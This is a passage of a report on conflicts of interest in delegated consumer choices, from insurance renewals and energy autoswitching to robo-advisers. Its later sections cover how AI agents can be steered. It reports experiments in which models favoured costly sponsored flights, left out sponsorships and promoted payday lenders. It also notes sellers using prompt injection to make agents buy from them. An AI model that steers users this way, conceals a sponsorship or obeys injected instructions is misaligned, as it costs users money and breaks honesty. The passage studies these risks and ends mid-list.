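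The ban's small effect on average prices is consistent with competition having already passed much of the profit on to new customers. If insurers had kept the extra money, a ban that worked should have lowered average prices much more. But the effect could also be small because insurers found other ways to earn the money, and Coen and colleagues have evidence that some did.

An analysis of 8 million requests for car insurance quotes on the price comparison website Compare the Market between 2019 and 2023 found that, after the ban, the one-third of insurers with the most existing customers went from offering roughly four policies each to six. The other insurers hardly changed the number they offered. The ban ties the renewal price to the price for new customers only within the same policy, and a newly launched policy has no existing customers. An insurer can therefore raise the price of its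 old policy for both groups and use the new policy to compete for new customers.

Coen and colleagues also looked at people who bought a policy and searched again a year later. For the median customer, renewing would have cost 40% more than the cheapest quote. Some had originally chosen a more expensive policy, perhaps for its features, but the gap was still more than 20% after subtracting that initial difference. The gap was larger for customers whose insurer had launched a new policy in the meantime.

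These people had at least searched again, so the authors expect the average customer to lose more. But they could calculate the excess only for the years after the ban, because before the ban an online quote could be lower than the automatic renewal price. So the 40% shows that staying is still expensive, but not whether the ban made it cheaper.

The two teams also interpret similar evidence differently. Chan and colleagues found that insurers still earn somewhat higher margins on longer-standing customers, and the FCA has mostly accepted the insurers' explanations. One explanation is that price-sensitive people buy low-margin policies and soon leave, while people who care about other features stay. Coen and colleagues regard the new policies as a way around the rule. The timing supports their view, and only the insurers with the most to gain expanded their range, but neither fact shows the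 motive behind any particular policy.

The ban may also have hurt the people it was meant to protect. Coen and colleagues estimated which customers were least likely to search again, such as those with cheap cars and those out of work because of illness or disability. In the years before the ban, when insurers could see it coming, entry prices for these customers rose relative to prices for active shoppers.

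Insurers continued to rely on defaults after the ban, and the share of home policies set to renew automatically rose from 54% to 70%.

An agent that renews insurance would usually miss these tactics if it checked only whether its user paid more than a new customer for the same policy. It would have to compare her policy with the whole market, including newer policies from her own insurer, and check that the cheaper ones cover what she needs.

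### Defaults that firms have reason to undo

A government can set a default that protects people who do nothing, instead of restricting prices. This works less well when a firm earns more from customers who leave the default. *When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) examines overdrafts in the United States. A bank there may charge a fee for covering most debit card overdrafts only if the customer has opted in, so customers who do nothing don't pay it.

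Defaults usually last because leaving them takes effort, but banks made it more of a burden to keep the overdraft default than to give it up, as Willis explains in *When Nudges Fail* (Credit Slips, 2013), a blog post about the article. She adds that firms can aim such pressure at the customers who would be worse off without the default. The people who leave may then be those who needed it most, and a regulator could easily mistake their opting out for an informed choice.

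Willis concludes that protective defaults are unlikely to work against firms with the motive and means to move people out of them, unless the law also restricts what the firms may do. Overdrafts are her main example, so the evidence for such a broad conclusion is limited. But her work does show a weakness in using retirement saving as a model for other markets, because the employers in the studies of automatic enrolment generally had little reason to push staff out of the plan.

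Employers could have a reason to set a low default saving rate in a retirement plan. *An Equilibrium Theory of Retirement Plan Design* (Bubb and Warren, 2020) argues that employers tend to cater to workers' mistakes instead of correcting them, and that this helps explain why many default rates are low. If an employer matches contributions in full up to 6% of pay, it pays $1,500 a year for a worker on $50,000 who stays at a 3% default. It would pay $3,000 if the default were 6% and she stayed there. The employer can advertise the full match and still save money on everyone who never changes the rate. It may have other motives for a low default, such as a worry that a higher rate would make staff opt out, so the rate alone doesn't prove that the employer is exploiting its workers.

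The provider of a consumer agent can be in the same position as the bank or the employer. If a broker such as Robinhood earned more when its agents traded without asking, it would have a reason to make approval requests frequent and tiresome, much as the banks made the overdraft default a burden to keep. A provider that earned commission from a user's current energy supplier could instead require a large saving before the agent switches suppliers. If the minimum were £100 a year, an agent correctly following its settings would leave the user on a tariff that cost £90 a year too much.

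## What earlier switching services and automated advisers did

People delegated such decisions long before AI agents could make them. Households let companies choose their energy tariffs, for example, and savers let advisers pick their funds. People hire a delegate because it knows more than they do. The standard problem is that this knowledge gap lets a delegate paid by a third party profit from a poor choice that the user has no way to recognise.

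Suppose the cheapest energy tariff on the market would save a household £200 a year, but its supplier pays no commission. Another tariff would save £130, and its supplier pays the switching service £40. The service moves the household to the second tariff. The household sees that its bill has fallen by £130 and is satisfied. To find out that it could have saved another £70, it would have to do the market search it had delegated to the service.

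### Automatic energy switching in Britain

According to Utility Week, automatic switching services like Switchcraft made money either from customers' subscriptions or from commissions that suppliers paid for each new customer.

Look After My Bills made its money from referral fees and moved people only to energy companies that would pay them, according to Money To The Masses' *Look After My Bills Review*. Flipper, which entered the market in 2016, took no money from suppliers. It charged users £25 a year and waived the fee if it couldn't save them at least £50, as loveMONEY's *Energy bills* reported at the launch. By 2020 the fee had risen to £30.

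The charity Citizens Advice found that some energy autoswitching services compared fewer than 15 of about 70 suppliers while claiming to cover most of the market. Its *Energy autoswitcher customers not always getting the best deals* reported that some customers of these services paid £70 a year more than if they had found a good deal and switched themselves, though customers of other services did get good deals. Ownership may explain some of the narrow searches. Which? (2020) reported that price comparison websites owned many of the services, and those services could move people only to suppliers that had an agreement with the parent website or paid it commission.

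Someone losing £70 to a narrow search would have been better off paying a £30 fee for a full one. But Flipper's terms also had a flaw, because it earned the same fee whether it saved the customer £50 or £250. The guarantee gave it a reason to find a saving of £50, but only the hope of keeping the customer gave it a reason to look further.

A higher price doesn't prove that commission distorted the choice. Look After My Bills also considered customer service and how easy it was to sign up with a supplier, and many households would pay a little more for better service. But a user couldn't tell whether a supplier had been left out for treating customers badly or for refusing to pay commission.

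Switching to a cheap tariff also carried the risk, unrelated to commission, that the new supplier would fail. One loveMONEY writer accepted a switch that promised to save £127, and the new supplier, Tonik, went bust within months. Scottish Power took over its customers, and the writer found the handover fairly painless.

In 2021 the same thing happened on a much larger scale. Wholesale energy prices rose, suppliers failed and the cheap tariffs disappeared. Flipper announced in September that it would close (Energy Live News, *Energy switching service exits the market*, 2021). Flipper said that supplier failures had affected 18,000 of its customers, according to Utility Week. Look After My Bills paused its automatic switching, so neither way of charging kept a service running when there were no cheaper tariffs to switch to.

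Flipper took no commission, so commission can't explain what happened to its customers. It looked for low prices, as promised, and some of the suppliers offering them failed when costs rose. Careful people searching by hand could have chosen the same suppliers. An AI agent told to keep a user's bills down could make the same mistake even if it served only her interests. She may also be slow to notice if the agent's provider closes the service, because she hired the agent to avoid watching the market.

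### Cash in automated portfolios

An automated investment adviser, or robo-adviser, is a program that builds a portfolio from a client's goals and tolerance for risk, then buys and sells to keep the mix on target. The American broker Charles Schwab advertised its version, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, as having no advisory fee and no hidden fees. But every portfolio included cash, which Schwab moved to its own bank. The bank lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid to clients.

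In 2022, three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to settle a case brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment firms. Schwab had told its robo-adviser clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much of their portfolios was held in cash. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), the firm's own data showed that under most market conditions, holding this cash would earn clients less money for the same risk. ThinkAdvisor (2022) quotes the SEC's finding that Schwab set the cash levels in advance so that its bank would earn at least a minimum amount. The cash levels ranged from 6% to 29.4% of the portfolio.

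The yearly cost of holding cash is the share of the portfolio in cash multiplied by the gap between the return on the other investments and the return on the cash. If a portfolio is 10% cash and the rest earns four percentage points more, the cost is 0.1 × 4, or 0.4% of the portfolio a year, which is $200 on $50,000. If the cash earns 3% and the rest earns 7%, a $10,000 portfolio with 10% in cash grows to about $68,000 over 30 years, compared with $76,000 if it all earned 7%.

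Most robo-advisers charge about 0.25% a year, according to an estimate by the financial commentator Michael Kitces quoted in ThinkAdvisor. If cash earns four percentage points less than the rest of a portfolio, holding 6% in cash costs the client about as much as that fee, and holding 29.4% costs nearly 1.2% a year. The 1.2% figure is probably too high for a typical client, because the portfolios with the most cash presumably went to cautious people whose other investments were also fairly safe and earned less.

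Schwab neither admitted nor denied the findings. It said in Retirement Income Journal's *Robo-advice settlement costs Schwab $185 million* that the case concerned old disclosures and that it had designed the portfolios to do well in different markets and to help clients weather volatility. Cash does help when markets fall. If the other investments return ten points less than cash in a bad year, a portfolio with 10% in cash returns one point more than a portfolio with none. So a client couldn't have told from a single year's results whether the cash was there for her benefit or the bank's.

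Some clients may also have paid no more in total than they would have paid a competitor. The SEC found that in Schwab's internal models, when investments such as shares did better than cash, clients lost about as much from holding the cash as they would have paid in an advisory fee. Part of the harm was that clients couldn't compare this loss with a fee. A saver can compare a 0.25% fee with another firm's, but to work out the loss from the cash she would have to know what the money would otherwise have earned.

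Nothing suggests that the program malfunctioned. It kept each portfolio at the cash level Schwab had chosen, and its regular trades would have restored that level whenever market movements changed it. The conflict of interest was in a default Schwab had set, so a test of whether the program followed its settings would have found nothing wrong.

### Sweeps for idle cash

Investment accounts also hold uninvested cash, such as dividends and recent deposits, which a cash sweep automatically moves into a product that pays interest. In January 2025, Merrill Lynch and two Wells Fargo firms agreed to pay a combined $60 million in penalties to settle SEC cases over their sweeps (SEC, 2025). A bank deposit was the only sweep option for most of the firms' advisory clients, and the firms or their affiliates set the interest rate.

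At Merrill Lynch, the sweep deposits at times paid almost four percentage points less than other cash products, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Incorporated* (2025). At Wells Fargo, the gap at times exceeded five points, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wells Fargo Clearing Services, LLC* (2025). With a four-point gap, a client who left $10,000 in the sweep for a year would earn $400 less. Little of that gap compensated for risk, because the alternatives included money market funds, which are also fairly safe, though deposit insurance doesn't cover them. Both companies also charged their advisory fee on the cash.

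The deposit was a default that clients could have changed, since both companies sold money market funds outside the sweep. When interest rates were low, the gap in yields was minimal and leaving cash in the sweep did little harm. As rates rose, the default stayed the same but the gap grew, and a client who did nothing lost more each month.

Both companies had disclosed that they earned money from the deposits, whereas Schwab had not made this clear to its clients. The SEC faulted the two companies for lacking adequate written procedures to consider clients' best interests when choosing sweep options and to make sure that advisers managed the cash properly. It didn't penalise them for the low rates themselves. The companies neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings. Wells Fargo had told clients in some documents that it had no duty to monitor the sweep or recommend changes, although it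 charged them for advice on the same cash.

For most of the period, Wells Fargo allowed up to 25% of an account to sit in the sweep in some programmes and set no limit in others. At a four-point gap in interest rates, a 25% balance costs the client 1% of the account a year. In October 2023 the firm cut the limit to 5% in programmes run by clients or their advisers, which reduced the largest possible loss at that gap to 0.2% a year. It restored the 25% limit in June 2024, when it began to pay a higher rate.

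### Do human advisers give bad advice because of their pay?

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent trained people to pose as clients of American financial advisers (*The Market for Financial Advice*, 2012). Some brought portfolios full of funds that had recently done well. Chasing returns in this way benefits advisers because it produces trades and fees. Others brought low-fee index funds, which copy a market index and earn advisers little.

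The advisers in the study tended to encourage clients to chase returns and to push actively managed funds, whose managers try to beat the market and charge more, even when the client already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio of index funds. An adviser who cared only about the client would have discouraged the return-chasing and left the index funds alone. In testimony to Congress, Schoar added that honest advisers may struggle to compete if others can attract poorly informed clients with exaggerated claims.

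This advice could come from disloyalty or from a sincere belief in active funds. One way to tell which is to look at how advisers invest their own money. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2018) examined this using records from two Canadian firms for 1999 to 2013, covering 3,276 advisers and about 488,000 clients. The advisers earned commission on the funds they sold and had no legal duty to put clients first.

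The advisers bought much the same investments for themselves as for their clients. The funds in their own accounts charged an average of 2.43% a year, compared with 2.36% for their clients' funds. Advisers held 1.2% of their investments in index funds and similar passive products, and clients held 1.5%. After costs, both groups earned about 3% a year less than a benchmark with similar risk, even when the advisers' returns included the commissions on their own purchases.

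Linnainmaa and colleagues have good evidence that advisers did not hold bad funds just to persuade clients to buy them too. More than 400 advisers left the business during the study, and those who kept their accounts still bought funds that were just as expensive for their type. Advisers with more of their own money at stake, relative to their clients' money, invested more like their clients. The average adviser would also have earned about 0.75 percentage points more a year by copying the clients' portfolios exactly, which makes no sense if advisers were keeping the good funds for themselves.

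The researchers also checked that advisers influenced clients, rather than just attracting people with the same tastes. When an adviser died, retired or quit, the firm usually transferred all their clients to one successor. Before the move, about 1% of a client's purchases coincided with purchases by the future adviser, and afterwards that share more than quadrupled.

This method can detect disloyalty. Linnainmaa and colleagues cite the economists Levitt and Syverson, who found that American estate agents leave their own homes on the market longer than their clients' homes and sell them for more. The Canadian advisers showed no comparable gap.

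Still, sincerity doesn't explain all of the advice. About three-quarters of the funds clients bought were ones their adviser neither bought nor held at the time, and an adviser's own habits predicted what clients did only moderately well. An earlier draft, *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), reported that advisers sometimes made trades that served only themselves. The results also come from two firms in one country.

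Sincere advice can also result from a conflict of interest. Linnainmaa and colleagues point out that a firm paid by commission could hire people who honestly believe in expensive funds. They doubt that this happened in their sample, because the advisers ran their own franchises and the firms hardly screened them. But commission could also make such advisers more common if they earn more and so stay in business longer. Clients didn't drive them out of business, since advisers who bought costly funds for themselves had, if anything, more clients than their peers.

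### Who paid, and what went wrong

When sellers paid the switching service or adviser, options that paid no commission or fee tended to be left out. Look After My Bills could not move a household to a supplier that refused to pay a referral fee. The Canadian advisers put almost no clients into index funds, though their own beliefs about investing, as well as commissions, may explain that. When a service looked free but the provider earned money through its own bank, as at Schwab, customers bore the cost through how their portfolios were invested.

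A user's fee removes a delegate's conflict of interest only if the delegate's other income doesn't depend on what it chooses for her. Flipper charged its users directly and had no reason to leave out a supplier. Wells Fargo and Merrill Lynch also charged their clients directly, but they still made money from the low-interest deposits. So the $15 a month that Rocket Money charges for Rowan isn't enough to show whether Rowan's choices are free of conflicts.

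These cases can't show how common each failure is or prove that pay caused it, because regulators and consumer groups look for problems and the services differed in much more than their pay. The Canadian study is also a reason not to infer disloyalty from a bad result. That mistake will be harder to avoid with AI agents, because an agent has no savings of its own to compare with the user's. A provider could also create the equivalent of the sincere but expensive adviser by accident. If it tries several versions of an agent and keeps the one that brings in the most revenue, it may select one that favours costly products.

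## How a provider can steer an agent

A provider steers an agent when it shapes the agent's choices in ways that benefit the provider but leave the user worse off. Steering toward the provider's own products or services is called self-preferencing. A steered agent can still follow every instruction the user gives. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds one seller offering it for $425 and another for $450, and buys from the second because its provider has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within the user's budget, and she may never learn about the cheaper offer.

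An agent can also do harm by leaving an insurance policy alone. Suppose a woman's home insurance will renew automatically at £620. A rival insurer offers the same cover for £480. Another insurer, a partner of the agent's provider, offers it for £510 and pays the provider £60 for each new customer. The agent's default setting is to switch if doing so saves her at least £100. Both offers meet that threshold, and an honest agent picks the £480 one, which saves her £140.

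### Errors, outside sellers and honest limits

An agent can waste its user's money without benefiting its provider. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees. Ordinary mistakes should favour the provider only some of the time, while steering favours it consistently. But if a provider discovers that a mistake brings in money and decides not to fix it, the mistake becomes steering.

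Outside sellers can also manipulate an agent. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe how prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, can make the model leak data. A seller could use the same technique on its website to make agents buy there. The provider may have been careless about security, but it hasn't steered the agent unless it took part or knowingly profited.

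Some limits on an agent's choices are legitimate, depending largely on what the provider has led the user to expect. Riedl and Desai cite an example from OpenAI's published specification for its models. A customer asks an assistant about a competitor's product, and the assistant declines and offers to describe the seller's own similar products. This is acceptable because the assistant represents the seller. The same instruction would be steering if the provider offered the agent as a way to shop around.

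Walmart's shopping assistant, Sparky, belongs in the same category as shop assistants, and few of its users would expect it to send them to another supermarket. Owens and Law report that Walmart's chief executive told investors that shoppers who used Sparky spent about 35% more than those who didn't. People with longer shopping lists may be more likely to use it, so the figure doesn't show that Sparky caused the extra spending, let alone that it left shoppers worse off.

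Other companies can also limit what an agent finds. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from shopping on its site, and that United Airlines announced restrictions on agents in November 2026. If Muse misses a cheaper offer on Amazon, Meta may not have steered the user, but she can't tell whether her agent couldn't reach the offer or its provider left it out.

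A developer's values can cost the user money too. Riedl and Desai describe an agent that buys a record player from the more expensive of two sellers because that seller opposes animal cruelty, a cause that fits the agent's training. They argue that this would fall short of the loyalty the law expects from a human agent. The provider gains nothing from the choice, however, so this isn't steering.

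### Channels of influence

The quickest way to steer an agent is through the system prompt, which models generally prioritise over what the user types. OpenAI's specification from February 2025, as Riedl and Desai summarise it, ranks the platform's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's. A provider could add one sentence telling the agent to treat prices within 10% of each other as equal and to prefer partners in a tie. Since £510 is within 10% of £480, the woman would get the partner's policy. A study cited by Owens and Law found that models often follow such commercial aims. But a written instruction leaves evidence that an employee could leak or a regulator could demand.

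Training can steer an agent without leaving a written instruction that someone could find. After a model has learned from ordinary text, its developer trains it on examples of preferred answers. People or another model then score its answers, and the developer adjusts it to give more answers like those that scored well. If purchases that earned commission scored higher, the model could learn to favour the companies that pay it. The maker of a budgeting app that runs on an AI laboratory's model probably has much less control over training than over the system prompt, so the company that could steer the agent this way may be the laboratory, not the company the user deals with.

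The provider can also choose which suppliers the agent searches. If the search covers only partners, as it did at some British energy switching services, the agent never receives the £480 offer. It moves the woman to the partner and can truthfully report that £510 was the lowest price it found.

Even with a full search, the provider can change how the agent ranks the results. Suppose that it gives each offer a score:

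score = user's saving + w × provider's commission

An honest agent sets w at 0. The rival scores 140 whatever w is, and the partner scores 110 + 60w, so the agent picks the partner if w is above 0.5, meaning that it counts each pound of commission as more than 50p of the user's money. The woman then loses £30 and the provider gains £60. If the provider gave her the £60, the partner's policy would cost her £450 and would be the best choice, so the harm depends on who keeps the commission.

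OpenAI once published a ranking factor that was tied to its own income. Its Instant Checkout feature, launched in September 2025, let people buy products inside ChatGPT, and merchants paid a small fee on each completed purchase. OpenAI said in *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) that the fee didn't influence product results. But when several merchants sold the same product, the ranking considered whether a merchant had enabled Instant Checkout, along with price, availability, quality and whether the merchant was the main seller.

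OpenAI said the ranking factor was meant to improve the user's experience, which is plausible because paying inside the chat takes fewer steps. But the merchants who had enabled the feature were also the ones who paid the fee. The announcement confirmed the ranking factor but gave no weights, so it doesn't show whether buyers were steered or whether any paid more as a result. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026) reported that OpenAI has since ended the checkout initiative.

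A provider's default settings can change the outcome even if the model is unbiased. For example, if the agent switches policies only when the saving is at least £150, it would let the old policy renew when the saving is smaller.

The provider also decides when the agent asks for confirmation. Fortune (2026) reports that Visa expects people to approve most agent purchases themselves at first. In November 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its personal agents, called Dots, pay for things. The wallet requires the user's approval for every purchase. Steele explains that users review the items and the total, choose a card, and confirm with a check such as a fingerprint.

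Requiring approval protects people better against unwanted purchases than against steering. A woman whose agent offers to cut her bill from £620 to £510 will probably agree, because the agent doesn't have to show her the £480 offer. A provider could also make the agent ask three questions before a move to the rival and none before a move to the partner. If she tends to ignore its messages, she will end up with the partner more often, even though she was free to approve either.

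OpenAI expects that users will later be able to approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, category or time. A £550 limit on home insurance would allow either the rival's policy or the partner's, and the agent would choose between them.

The user's data can affect the price as well as the choice. Suppose the provider tells its partner that the woman now pays £620 and that the agent needs a saving of £100. If the search leaves out the rival, the partner can raise its quote from £510 to £520 and still win her business. Using data about a person to set their price is called surveillance pricing, and the Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* describes agents as "a dream scenario" for it.

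Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that an agent can piece together signs of financial distress or cognitive decline from data it gathered for unrelated tasks. A provider could use such signs to steer the people least likely to notice, though their brief gives no case of a provider doing this.

### When the agent does nothing

Two small changes can do more harm together than either does alone. The table shows what happens to the woman's policy if the provider leaves the rival out of the search, raises the minimum saving from £100 to £120, or does both.

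| Offers searched | Minimum saving | What the agent does | Cost to the user compared with the best offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | £100 | Switches to the rival at £480 | £0 |
| All | £120 | Switches to the rival at £480 | £0 |
| Rival left out | £100 | Switches to the partner at £510 | £30 |
| Rival left out | £120 | Renews at £620 | £140 |

Raising the minimum saving does no harm on its own, because the agent can still switch the woman to the rival, which saves her £140. Leaving out the rival on its own costs her £30, because the agent switches her to the partner, which saves her only £110. With both changes, £110 is below the minimum, so the policy renews and she loses the full £140. Testing the two settings separately would show a loss of only £30.

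The agent's log would look fine, because every entry would be true and the agent would have followed its rule. The log would show that the best offer the agent found was £510, which would save £110, and that the agent didn't switch because the minimum saving required was £120.

A provider that did this would lose its £60 commission, so it would need another reason to prefer renewal. For example, the current insurer might pay it £80 for every customer who stays. Without such a gain, the settings would be bad for the user but wouldn't amount to steering. A high minimum can also have an honest purpose, since switching takes some effort and a new insurer may handle claims worse.

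Steering is especially hard to notice when the agent fails to act. If an agent switches someone to a poor insurance policy, the new documents or the payment to an unfamiliar company might lead her to check the price. If it fails to switch her to a better one, she sees the same renewal she would have seen without an agent. ChatGPT Wallet records each purchase, but that record can't include purchases the agent should have made and didn't.

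This also gives providers a reason to make agents too passive, even if no insurer pays them for renewals. A customer may complain to the provider if the agent switches her to an insurer she dislikes, but she can't complain about a missed saving if she doesn't know about it.

### Who pays the provider

How much a provider gains from steering depends on where its money comes from. At OpenAI, the most visible source is advertising. The company set out its plans on January 16 in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) and began showing ads on February 9, at first to American adults on the free version or the $8-a-month Go plan. By the end of August, ad revenue was running at $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

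The ads are labeled and appear below ChatGPT's answers. The system chooses them based partly on the current conversation and, if the user's settings allow, on their wider activity in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, describes an auction that takes account of both bids and relevance. A common version of such an auction multiplies the two. An insurer that bids $5 a click with a relevance of 0.4 scores 2, and loses to one that bids $3 with a relevance of 0.9, which scores 2.7. The winner pays about $2.22 a click, just enough to match the runner-up's score.

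Such a score mixes the advertiser's money with the user's interests, much as the commission formula does. That is acceptable for a labelled ad that the user can ignore, but it would be a serious problem if an agent used the same kind of score to choose her insurer.

OpenAI says that ads never influence ChatGPT's answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes one system that writes the reply and a separate one that finds matching ads, so a failure in the ad service doesn't delay the reply. This separation makes the promise more credible, but the account comes from OpenAI. The separation also doesn't rule out influence through training, though this gap doesn't show that OpenAI has broken its promise. OpenAI made the promise ten months before it launched ChatGPT Wallet, and the promise would be clearer if it also covered what agents buy.

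The Wallet is initially open only to American subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, a plan on which OpenAI shows no ads. OpenAI also takes no cut of Wallet purchases at first, according to a CNBC report cited in *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (Owen, 2026). So OpenAI seems to have little direct financial reason to steer these purchases for now. CNBC also reported that the purchases could eventually become a new source of revenue. A commission would create a stronger conflict of interest than a subscription does, especially if some sellers paid more than others.

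A provider paid through subscriptions has less reason to steer its agent, except when a user is deciding whether to cancel the provider's own plan. But most users don't pay, so subscriptions don't cover the cost of serving them. ChatGPT had nearly 100 million paying users by the end of September, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026), or roughly one in twelve of its 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI presents advertising as a way to help fund access for the rest.

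Amazon has a different conflict because it sells products itself. In April 2025 it introduced "Buy for Me", an agent that buys products from other websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. The feature covers products that Amazon doesn't sell, but Amazon can still favor its own sales by influencing whether a shopper uses the feature or settles for a similar product from Amazon. It can also collect data on what she buys from competitors.

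In May 2026 Amazon combined these abilities in Alexa for Shopping, which recommends products based on a user's shopping history, preferences and audio data. Genasci Smith and colleagues write that Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives, or whether profit margins and advertising deals affect the recommendations. They argue that Amazon has an incentive to keep people in its app and might steer them toward its advertisers, but they give no example of the agent recommending a worse product for Amazon's benefit. Amazon has blocked Meta's agent, Muse, so shoppers can't use it to check whether Alexa for Shopping missed a better offer on Amazon's site.

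## What experiments show about whom agents favour

Suppose an agent books a $1,300 flight when a similar one costs $600. The user can't tell from the charge why the agent chose it. If the agent was following an instruction in its provider's system prompt to favour that airline, it was disloyal. If it chose the flight because a booking site listed it first, it was susceptible to outside pressure, and its provider may have gained nothing. A more capable agent might be less influenced by the site's layout, but capability doesn't help the user if the agent is competently doing what its provider wants.

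### A hint from the provider

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how readily models act on a provider's commercial interest. They had 23 models act as assistants on a flight booking site. The system prompt named three sponsoring airlines and hinted that the model should favour them, for example by asking it to prioritise displaying their flights. A customer then asked for a flight to Mumbai, and the model could choose between a sponsored flight costing $1,200 to $1,500 and a similar unsponsored one costing $500 to $699.

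Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The results did not differ significantly across three wordings of the hint.

In a second experiment, the customer asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. The table shows how often four of the models recommended the sponsored flight in the first experiment, and how often they brought it up anyway in the second. The last two columns cover only the replies in the second experiment that brought up the sponsored flight. The ranges reflect different customers and reasoning settings.

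| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Brought it up unasked | Described it more favourably | Left out the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 93–97% | 35–38% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–94% | 18–51% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 66–93% | 3–34% | 65–74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 56–90% | 0–4% | 95–100% |

None of the four models does best on every measure. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never praised the sponsored flight, but it hardly ever told the customer about the sponsorship. Grok 4.1 Fast praised the sponsored flight nearly every time but disclosed the sponsorship more often. The researchers found no false statements about either flight, and most of the newer models gave the price. The hint didn't mention disclosure, so the models may have left out the sponsorship without intending to hide it, but the customer is uninformed either way.

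A third experiment gave the models an easy way to refuse. The system prompt asked them to promote two payday lenders, which make expensive short-term loans, when they believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. The user was short of money for an expense such as rent or a car repair. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested the lenders in at most 1% of its replies, while the other nine models did so in at least 60%. When the sponsors were study services and the user needed help with a maths problem, GPT-5.1 never advertised them, but Claude Opus 4.5 did so in a quarter of its replies. How often a model promotes sponsors in one kind of task is therefore a poor guide to how often it will in another.

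The 28% for Claude Opus 4.5 in the first experiment is an average of two very different results. The model never recommended the sponsored flight when it reasoned at length before answering, which implies a rate above 50% when it didn't. A provider that shortened reasoning to save money on computing could therefore change whom its agent favours without meaning to. Across all the models, though, longer reasoning made the sponsored recommendation 17.5 percentage points more common for customers who seemed well off and had no clear effect for the others.

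Newer models have since replaced the ones in this study, so the exact rates are out of date. The study doesn't show which way the rates have moved since, because the trend differed between model families. Larger and newer models favoured the sponsor less in the Claude and Gemini families, slightly less in the GPT family, and more in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families.

### The customer's wealth and the size of the commission

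The models gave worse advice to customers who seemed richer. On average, they recommended the sponsored flight 64.1% of the time to customers with jobs such as neurosurgeon, and 48.6% of the time to customers who worked in fast food or a warehouse. The gap was 57 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and 2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5.

Wealth may not explain all of this, because a model could also have been reacting to the reason for the trip. The richer customers in the test were flying to a concert or a holiday, while the poorer ones had a family emergency or a problem with a landlord.

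Wu and colleagues also ran a version that stated the customer's funds and the site's commission. They fitted this equation to each model's choices:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α + β(c₀ − c₁)/w + γrc₁

Here p is the probability that the model recommends the sponsored flight, c₀ is the price of the cheap flight, c₁ is the price of the sponsored flight, w is the customer's wealth, and r is the commission rate. A large β means the model gives weight to the customer's loss, and a large γ means it gives weight to the company's gain. The researchers rescaled both terms so that β and γ are comparable.

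Most models responded to the customer's loss, but their response to the commission was less consistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, β was 2.57 and γ was 0.01. A rise of one standard deviation in the customer's loss relative to her wealth cut the odds of a sponsored recommendation by a factor of about 13 (e^2.57), while an equally large rise in the commission left the odds almost unchanged. For GPT-5.1, β was 0.81 and γ was 0.35, so the same rise in the loss cut the odds by a factor of 2.2, and the same rise in the commission raised them by a factor of 1.4. When the customer had only enough money for the cheap flight, the models still recommended the sponsored one 21% of the time on average.

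Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated this part of the study with GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that the commission had almost no effect. Raising it from 1% to 20% changed the share of sponsored recommendations by at most 5 percentage points, and the share fell about as often as it rose. Raising the customer's funds from $500 to $200,000 increased the share by 78 to 80 points. Much of that increase occurred because a customer with $500 can't afford a $1,200 ticket. Between $5,000 and $200,000, the increase was about 20 points.

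The models seem to act on the hint regardless of the commission, since it works about as well when the commission is small as when it is large. A large commission does give a provider more reason to write the hint. A provider could therefore cost its users $700 a ticket to gain $13.

### What the replication confirmed

Maier and colleagues repeated the main experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. On average, the open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time and the two OpenAI models 53%. All ten open-weight models recommended it more often to customers who seemed well off.

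The replication reproduced the overall pattern more closely than the specific rates. Only three of its twelve models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, compared with 18 of 23 in the original study. Both studies used language models to classify replies, and the measured rate also depends on which model does the classifying. In the replication, one model classified 47% of a set of 1,000 replies as sponsored recommendations, while another classified 71% of the same replies that way.

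The replication also reports a close match for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with an α of 0.81 against 0.86 in the original, but the two figures appear to be on different scales. The 0.81 is on the logarithmic scale of the equation above and corresponds to a probability of 69%. The 0.86 must be a probability, because the original study gives a value of 0 to a model that never recommended the sponsored flight. As probabilities, the two results are 17 percentage points apart.

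The first attempt at the replication went wrong in three ways, and Maier and colleagues noticed only because their results disagreed with the published ones:

- They limited the judge's replies to 64 tokens, or pieces of words. The judge used these up on its own reasoning and never reached a verdict, so the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7% when they had expected about 65%.
- Some models put their answer in a field meant for reasoning, and the program stored an empty reply.
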